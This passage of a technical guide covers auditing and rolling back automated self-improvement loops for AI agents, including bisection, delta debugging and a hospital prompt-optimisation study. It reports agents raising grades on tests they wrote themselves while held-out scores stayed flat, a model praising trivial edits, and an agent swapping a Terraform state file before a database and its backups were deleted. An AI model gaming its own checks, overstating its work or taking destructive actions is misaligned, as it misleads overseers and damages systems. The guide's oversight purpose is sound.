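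The loop's own score can also rise while the held-out score stays flat. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 built agents, graded them on tests it had written, and kept each version that raised its grade. These grades rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, but the held-out scores rose by only 3.2. In 6 of 24 steps, the grade went up and the held-out score did not change.

Long runs don't always end this way. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), held-out scores rose at every checkpoint, from 0.69 to 0.86 on DS-1000. An operator without a held-out set can often build one from requests that arrived after the loop's last round, then run the saved versions on it. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used a similar method, adding a second set of tasks after optimisers had worked on a first. GEPA gained strongly on the first set, but its gains carried over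 weakly or turned into losses once the new tasks were added.

An agent's average success rate can rise even when it stops solving some tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen agents that had gone through automated optimisation loops with their original versions, giving each agent eight attempts at every task. All sixteen solved some tasks that the original had never solved, and failed every attempt at others that the original had solved at least once. One agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points. Some of these losses are probably chance, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. If a task used to succeed in seven attempts out of eight and now always fails, that is much stronger evidence of damage.

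Another warning sign is a configuration that grows without a measured gain in performance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examined a model's edits to an agent for command-line tasks and found that they were sensible and well argued but improved performance only marginally. Most edits stored fixes that a competent agent could have rediscovered within a single run. They saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, but rarely helped it solve tasks it had been failing.

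Settings that nobody can trace to a source or a test are also suspect. In *RSI-Opt*, 9 of the 20 agents that edited the playbook and library reached their limit on calls or time before writing a changelog entry, but the loop kept their edits. One of these nine agents produced the final version. Software can prevent missing entries by recording every edit automatically.

Finally, a grand justification for a tiny edit suggests that the model's assessment of its own work is wrong. In one case, GPT-4o's output praised a prompt in which little more than the labels had changed. Operators can find such cases by listing each change's size and measured gain next to the model's stated reason.

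### Auditing each setting

Warning signs show where to look but do not prove that a particular setting is wrong. To establish whether it is, the operator asks three questions about each setting the loop changed.

1. Does it exist? A query to the live system shows whether the name is real, which unit it uses and whether the new value is active. For a package, the operator also checks the publisher.
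2. Does its effect recur? The operator measures performance with the setting, without it, and with it again, on the same machine and tasks. A real effect disappears when the setting goes and returns when it comes back. If performance drops after the removal but does not recover, something else has probably changed, such as the contents of a cache.
3. What evidence supported it? A passage in the right version of the manual, a measurement or a command trace counts as evidence. The model's explanation does not.

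The answers lead to different actions:

| Finding | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The setting does not exist | An invented parameter | Delete it and check what refers to it |
| The benefit recurs and the reason is sound | A larger cache for a workload that rereads its data | Keep it, and record the version and workload |
| The benefit recurs but the reason is false | Checksums turned off because "the hardware catches every error" | Undo it if the score could miss harm, otherwise keep it and correct the reason |
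| No effect, and no evidence | A connection limit far above what the workload needs | Restore the default |
| No effect on the score, but a sound protective purpose | A limit that only matters during a failure | Keep it |

Without the third question, an audit would remove protective settings and keep harmful ones that raise the score.

Random variation complicates the second question. Suppose the loop adopted 32 changes, none of which does any harm, and each removal test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a change as harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm is

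1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

Repeating the test on fresh tasks for only the flagged changes would eliminate most false alarms at little extra cost.

### Removal tests and bisection

Testing the removal of each of the 32 changes takes 32 tests, or 16 hours at half an hour per test. If a single change caused a known fault, bisection can find it in five tests, or two and a half hours. The operator starts with the original configuration and adds the first 16 changes. If the fault appears, its cause is among those 16, and if not, it is among the other 16. Each further test halves the number of possible causes, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1.

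In the SEAGym run with the wrong message format, the agent worked after update 12 and failed after update 16. Two more tests would have found which of updates 13 to 16 caused the fault. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed it, because update 20 had repaired it.

The five tests can't replace the full audit, because they find the cause of a fault that someone has already noticed and leave the other 31 changes unexamined. Bisection is also sensitive to noise, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test gives the right answer 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time.

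Interacting changes cause a more basic problem. Suppose change 7 adds an instruction for an agent to explore more before acting, change 25 limits its number of steps, and tasks fail only when both are present. If the operator tests changes 1 to 16 and changes 17 to 32 separately, both halves work. If the operator instead adds the changes in their original order, the fault appears with change 25, and the search identifies only change 25 as the cause, though it may be more sensible than change 7.

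Removal tests work in this example because removing either change cures the fault. They fail when either of two changes is enough to cause the fault, because the fault remains whichever one the operator removes. They can also mislead when a later change depends on an error, as with the database whose sorting memory had grown to fill the space left by a cache that was too small. Removing every pair in turn would take 496 tests.

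Delta debugging is a more systematic search for such combinations. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* explains that the method isolates a set of changes that are all relevant to the failure. If neither half of the changes causes the failure alone, it divides them into smaller groups, then tests each group on its own and the full set without that group. *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022) gives a worst case of n² + 3n tests for n changes, or 1,120 tests for 32 changes.

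The search is usually much shorter when few changes are at fault. *Multi-level analysis of compiler induced variability and performance tradeoffs* (2018) reports that the length of the search grows with k² log N, where k is the number of faulty elements among N. If a large share of the changes are faulty, testing them one at a time can be faster. *Causal Testing* (2018) reports that interactions between changes can leave several different sets of changes that cannot be reduced further, so the first set found may not be the only explanation.

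Changes also interact in real loops. Wang and colleagues took two groups of related changes, A and B, from each of eight improved agents and added each group separately to the original agent. The table shows three of the eight cases, with average success in percent. HyperAgents and AHE are methods for rewriting agents, and MiniSWE and Codex are the agents they rewrote.

| Case | Original | Group A only | Group B only | Complete new version |
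|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE, banking tasks | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| AHE, Codex, banking tasks | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| HyperAgents, Codex, command-line tasks | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |

In the last case, keeping only one of the groups would have brought the score below the original, although the complete version scored above it. In the first case, group A alone scored higher than the complete version. However, success rates varied by two to five points between passes through the tasks. Even after averaging eight passes, differences of two or three points could be chance, including the gain in the last row. It makes sense to remove related changes together and test the remaining configuration as a whole.

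### What rollback restores

Once the operator knows which change is at fault, they can restore the version from before it, which is quick but also discards every later improvement. They can instead remove only the faulty change, which keeps the later improvements, but some of them may depend on it. A safe compromise is to restore the old version first and then add the later changes back in groups, testing after each group.

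Neither approach undoes everything that happened while the bad configuration was running.

| What changed | Does restoring the configuration undo it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, prompts and code | Yes, though some parameters need a restart | A check of the active values |
| Data damaged by a bad setting | No | A backup, or repair of each record |
| Logs, stored rules and skills | Usually not | Corrected entries, and a search for rules derived from affected runs |
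| Emails, payments and deletions elsewhere | No | A separate remedy for each, if one exists |

Turning PostgreSQL's fsync back on protects future writes but does not repair a database that a power cut has already damaged. Deleted rules can return if the records they were based on stay unchanged.

Restoring an agent to a saved state can also create new errors. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that payment systems, mailboxes and databases generally do not roll back with the agent. If the agent paid an invoice after the save, the restored agent will not remember the payment and may pay again. The operator should compare the restored state with outside records before letting the agent continue.

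*Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it surveys, and undoing outside effects is even rarer. To repair these effects, an operator needs to know which actions followed from which stored fact. The agent's software has to record that link when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

Acting on a false belief can destroy both a system and the backups needed to restore it, as in an incident reported by Fortune (2026). In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file, which lists the resources it manages. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's destroy command, believing it would remove only newly created resources. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the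 current state file with an older one. The command deleted the database, network and servers of his live course platform, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots were also deleted.

The account documents Grigorev's own false belief rather than a hallucination by the model, and the incident did not involve an optimisation loop. But a loop with the same permissions could do the same damage. Comparing the state file with the live resources would have exposed the error, and a backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have survived.

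### What approval and health checks miss

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe step by step how their code-rewriting system replaces a running agent.

1. MOSS tells the user that a new version is ready. The user can read the plan, the code changes and the test scores.
2. The user gives the command to install it.
3. Software restarts the agent in the new version and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. It checks for a recent sign of activity, whether the agent's container (the isolated environment it runs in) is up, and whether two status commands succeed.
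4. After three successful checks in a row, the new version stays. Otherwise, the software restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record.

These checks can detect a new version that crashes or fails to start, but not one that runs normally and gives wrong answers. They can also finish within seconds, before a slow memory leak or a rare fault appears. An agent that has lost a protection against data corruption would also pass.

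MOSS keeps the user's conversations, memory, credentials and agent settings outside the container so that an update does not wipe them. A rollback also leaves them unchanged, so any false entry that the new version wrote to memory will still be there after the return to the old version.

User approval adds a check on the purpose of a change, but language models produce much of what the user reads. A model diagnoses the failures, writes the plan, reviews the code and scores the results. If the diagnosis is wrong, the plan will probably repeat the error.

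In a test with the agent OpenClaw, MOSS raised the average score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61 in one round. The test provides little evidence about the safeguards, because Cai and colleagues automated the user's approval. They also scored the new version on the same four tasks MOSS had set out to fix. One of its changes prevents the agent from combining several lookups in a single command, whatever the task, and the experiment did not measure whether this broke anything that had worked before. In their later theory of reliable self-evolution, Cai and colleagues say such losses remain a concern even with user approval and rollback.

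### A loop that stopped finding patients

A study at Massachusetts General Hospital shows how a good score can hide a complete failure. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, used a program called Pythia to improve prompts for finding symptoms in medical notes. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for three symptoms: shortness of breath (present in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%) and brain fog linked to Long COVID (3%).

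Cagan and colleagues split the notes into 200 for development and 200 for validation. Each run began with a prompt that contained little more than the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, the model Llama 3.1 70B classified the development notes, explained its errors and rewrote the prompt. Pythia optimised the prompt for both sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it classified correctly).

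For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6, the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Only about six of the 200 notes (3%) describe brain fog, so a program that always answers "no" is right about 97% of the time. A loop that accepted changes based on accuracy would have rated the prompts from rounds 3 and 6 highly.

F1 scores on the validation notes were lower in the last round than in the first for all three symptoms. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because it drops to zero when the system finds no cases.

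| Symptom | Round 1 | Round 7 | With a guiding agent | Best round in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues' statement that rarer symptoms were affected more is true of the swings in sensitivity but not of the F1 score, which fell by 45% for shortness of breath but only 17% for chest pain, the rarer symptom.

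The researchers tried two remedies. One was a guiding agent that watched the results and told the system to change direction whenever they stopped improving. For brain fog, this raised the F1 score to 0.47 on the development notes but left it at zero on the validation notes, so the prompt had adapted to the notes it was written from. Massachusetts General Hospital's summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says the guiding agent intensified the swings, but the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes and more overfitting.

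The other remedy, a selector agent, let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 score on the development notes. It chose round 1 for all three symptoms and so avoided the later collapses. For brain fog, Cagan and colleagues report a 331% improvement over a list of search terms compiled by experts, but that list had flagged every note as positive.

The selector chooses a prompt by reusing the development notes, which had already supplied the errors that shaped the prompts. The prompts' scores on these notes are therefore likely to be too high, and six or so cases of brain fog are too few to rank seven prompts reliably. According to the description of the procedure, the selector does not reuse the validation notes to make its choice. One formula in the paper conflicts with the rest of the text by defining the goal as the best result on the validation notes.

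Cagan and colleagues compared the remedies on the same 200 validation notes, so their preference for the selector still needs to be tested on new notes. The round 2 score of 0.44 was the best of seven results on those notes and probably overstates how good that prompt is. Because the selector always chose round 1, stopping after one round would have done equally well. The study shows that keeping early versions is useful, but not that the selector can recognise a good later one.

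### When to stop

An operator should set the stopping rules before the loop starts and have ordinary software enforce them, since some models go on editing long after their changes have stopped helping. A reasonable set would stop the loop when:

- it reaches a fixed limit on rounds or spending;
- a set number of rounds has passed without a gain that a repeat measurement confirms;
- two held-out checks in a row fall below the best earlier result by more than random variation would explain;
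- the gains still possible are too small for the available tests to detect, or breakages are likely to outnumber repairs;
- the evaluator's code changes, a command trace is missing, or the loop attempts an irreversible action without approval.

The last of these requires an immediate halt and an audit. The others end the search but leave the existing configuration in use if it passes a final test.

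A limit on rounds without progress can save a lot of money. Wang and colleagues ran four improvement methods for 20 generations each. In four settings, one method, A-Evolve, selected its final version from generations 1, 1, 4 and 2, so none of the last 16 generations in any run produced the selected version. These runs cost between about $980 and $1,520 each. But on command-line tasks, AHE, another of the four methods, selected versions from generations 18 and 20, which an early stop would have missed. The limit should therefore depend on how much another round costs and how much a further gain would be worth.

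MOSS has a rule of this kind. If none of the qualities it scores improves for several rounds, it stops and offers the best version so far. It reports this result as "converged", the same term it uses when it has fixed the failures, so users should check which happened before installing the new version.

Stopping a loop also requires choosing which version to keep, and the latest is often not the best. The original configuration should always be among the candidates. In three of A-Evolve's four settings, the selected version had a lower average success rate than the agent it started from, though by only 1.2 to 2.2 points.

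Choosing among saved versions requires separate data. *RSI-Opt* notes that picking its better early version from the held-out results would require an untouched test suite. An operator with 600 labelled tasks could use 200 to develop changes, 200 to choose one of the saved versions, and the last 200 once, to measure the chosen version. A set of 200 tasks would include only about six examples of brain fog, which makes up 3% of cases, so the operator should collect more examples of rare but important cases like this and report their results separately.
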